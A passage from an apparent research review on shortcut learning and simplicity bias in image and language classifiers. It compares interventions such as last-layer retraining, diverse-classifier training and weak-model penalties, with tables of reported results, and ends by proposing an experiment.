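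The comparison also includes a network without residual connections, which are one candidate for a shared component. That network, VGG-11, had the highest error of the four on all three datasets after training on strongly skewed data. Networks can therefore learn shortcuts without residual connections, though these connections may still affect which cues a network uses. Tsoy and Konstantinov studied only images and did not measure texture bias.

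### How reliable a cue is early in training

A network's preference for a cue may also depend on when during training the cue was useful. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) blended one of ten artificial textures into each CIFAR-10 photograph. They varied how often the texture matched the object's class but kept its visibility constant. At a 10% match rate, which is chance for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the texture gives no information about the class. At 75%, it gives about half the information needed to identify the class.

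They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 this way, then continued training on images where texture strongly predicted the label. The table gives the average share of conflicting images that the networks classified by texture.

| Match rate in early training | Before further training | After 1 pass through the new data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
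| 25% | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |

Early reliability clearly affected the first rule the networks learned, but one pass through the new data erased most of the benefit. The benefit lasted longer in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After one pass, a small network still identified 63% of conflicting digits correctly if the texture had matched 25% of the time in early training, compared with 13% if it had matched 75%.

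Degrading the images did not help when the texture still matched the label perfectly. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way followed texture in 98% of conflicting images even before the further training. Degrading the whole image therefore does not have the same effect as making one cue less reliable.

How well the texture predicted the label can explain the differences between conditions, but its simplicity can't, because the texture was the same in every condition. Ease of extraction may still explain why the networks switched to texture so quickly once it became reliable, but Park and colleagues didn't measure how many examples the networks need to learn the texture and the object.

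They also used last-layer retraining to induce a shortcut instead of removing one. They trained only a final classifier on the textured images, using seven sets of fixed features, including those of pretrained networks. Texture answers rose from 5% when the texture matched in 10% of images to 86% when it always matched. A biased final layer can therefore create a shortcut even when the features contain plenty of information about the object. The textures were artificial overlays, so the experiment doesn't show that early training history explains texture bias in ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

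### Weakening the preference for simplicity

The interventions so far changed the data or repaired the weights. A more direct test of the simplicity explanation is to make complex rules more attractive during training. Teney and colleagues did so by training many classifiers together and penalising them for responding to the same features:

total loss = sum of the classification losses + λ × similarity of the classifiers' gradients

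Here, a classifier's gradient measures how its output changes with each input feature. If ordinary training always finds the simplest rule, classifiers forced to differ from one another have to find more complex rules.

They tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and an object photograph. Each image predicted the label. For each column, the table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in the set when only one of the four images still predicted the label. Guessing would score 50%.

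| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 diverse classifiers | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One classifier trained on that image alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The gains on real photographs were much smaller. On pictures of activities such as climbing, where the test images showed different places from the training images, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On unseen styles in PACS, it rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues used OOD data to identify the best classifier.

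One comparison suggests that these tasks involve different problems. A penalty on squared outputs, the same kind that Puli and colleagues use to equalise margins, reached 67.0% on the activity pictures, nearly matching the diverse set. On the collages, it left the classifiers at chance on everything but the digit. Every part of a collage predicts the label perfectly, so a rule based on the digit can already give equal margins. The penalty then has no uneven margins to correct, even though the classifiers prefer the simplest feature just as strongly.

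Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use a deliberately weak model to identify simple cues. They first train this model on the task, then train the main network with an added penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ × I(main predictions; weak model's predictions | label)

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much about one model's predictions can be inferred from the other's once the label is known. The penalty conditions on the label because two accurate models will often agree anyway. It discourages the network from repeating the weak model's mistakes, such as classifying landbirds on water as waterbirds.

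A separate experiment tested whether the shortcuts were simple. A shallow network distinguished water from land backgrounds with 78.4% accuracy, but reached only 60.4% when distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds cut out of their backgrounds. A ResNet-50 reached 96.2% on the cut-out birds. These results support the common view that the backgrounds in Waterbirds are simpler than the birds, at least for a shallow network, and they don't depend on which features the ResNet-50 later relied on.

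In CelebA, gender and hair colour differed little in complexity, and the penalty did little to improve worst-group accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues expected this, since their method targets only simple shortcuts. Yet last-layer retraining nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and the losses that equalise margins also raised it. Networks therefore seem to rely on the spurious correlation in CelebA for reasons other than its simplicity, which is evidence against a single mechanism driven by simplicity.

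Changing the architecture can also alter the preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* replaces ReLU with activation functions made of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with a given function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on separate validation data. For images that paired a digit with an object, the researchers steered networks towards the object by using validation images in which only the object predicted the label. The method thus relied on information about the intended feature that ordinary training data lack.

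On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions gave almost no improvement, and some closely resembled common ones. On tabular data such as electricity records, where a small change in one column can reverse the answer, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees by letting networks learn more complex functions. Reducing simplicity bias in general would therefore not necessarily improve image classifiers, since the same preference that leads to a shortcut on one task may be close to ideal on another.

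### One change and three failures

The interventions covered different failures:

| Intervention | Texture bias | Language artifact | Accuracy on new data or rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge maps and stylised images (Mummadi and colleagues) | yes | no | corrupted photographs |
| New last layer (Kirichenko and colleagues) | yes | negation words | rare groups, corrupted photographs, renditions |
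| Clean and skewed blocks (Tsoy and Konstantinov) | no | no | images without the shortcut |
| Early cue reliability (Park and colleagues) | artificial textures | no | artificial conflicts only |
| Diverse classifiers (Teney and colleagues) | no | no | new places and styles |
| Penalty based on a weak model (Vasudeva and colleagues) | yes | negation words | rare groups, new hospitals |
| Learned activation functions (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*) | no | no | artificial pairs only |

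Last-layer retraining and the penalty from Vasudeva and colleagues both address all three failures. Retraining needs different balancing data for each cue, so it can't show whether a single preference causes them all. The penalty comes closer to showing this because it targets simplicity itself. Vasudeva and colleagues tested it on ten benchmarks of images, text and tables, as well as on data from earlier work on texture and simplicity bias, and report better OOD and worst-group accuracy overall. But the weak model it uses changes with the task, from a shallow image network to a shallow text network, and researchers have to choose how weak to make it. On Waterbirds, a linear model was too weak to learn the background, while a ResNet was strong enough to learn the bird as well.

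None of these studies varied the strength of a single preference in steps while measuring all three failures. An experiment could do this by applying the penalty at several strengths to an image classifier and a language model. Before training, the researchers would measure how many examples the classifier needs to learn texture and shape from ImageNet photographs, and how many the language model needs to learn negation cues and the actual relation between two sentences. They would use these measurements to predict which failures should shrink and by how much, and would compare networks with equal in-distribution accuracy.

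The experiment would also need shortcuts that are no simpler than the core feature, such as gender in CelebA. If the penalty reduced reliance on those just as much, its effect would not depend on simplicity. If it reduced reliance on negation and backgrounds but left texture bias unchanged, texture bias would need a separate explanation, perhaps how well texture predicts the label in ImageNet. The results would strongly support a shared preference for simplicity if all the failures shrank in line with the earlier measurements while reliance on the CelebA shortcut stayed the same.
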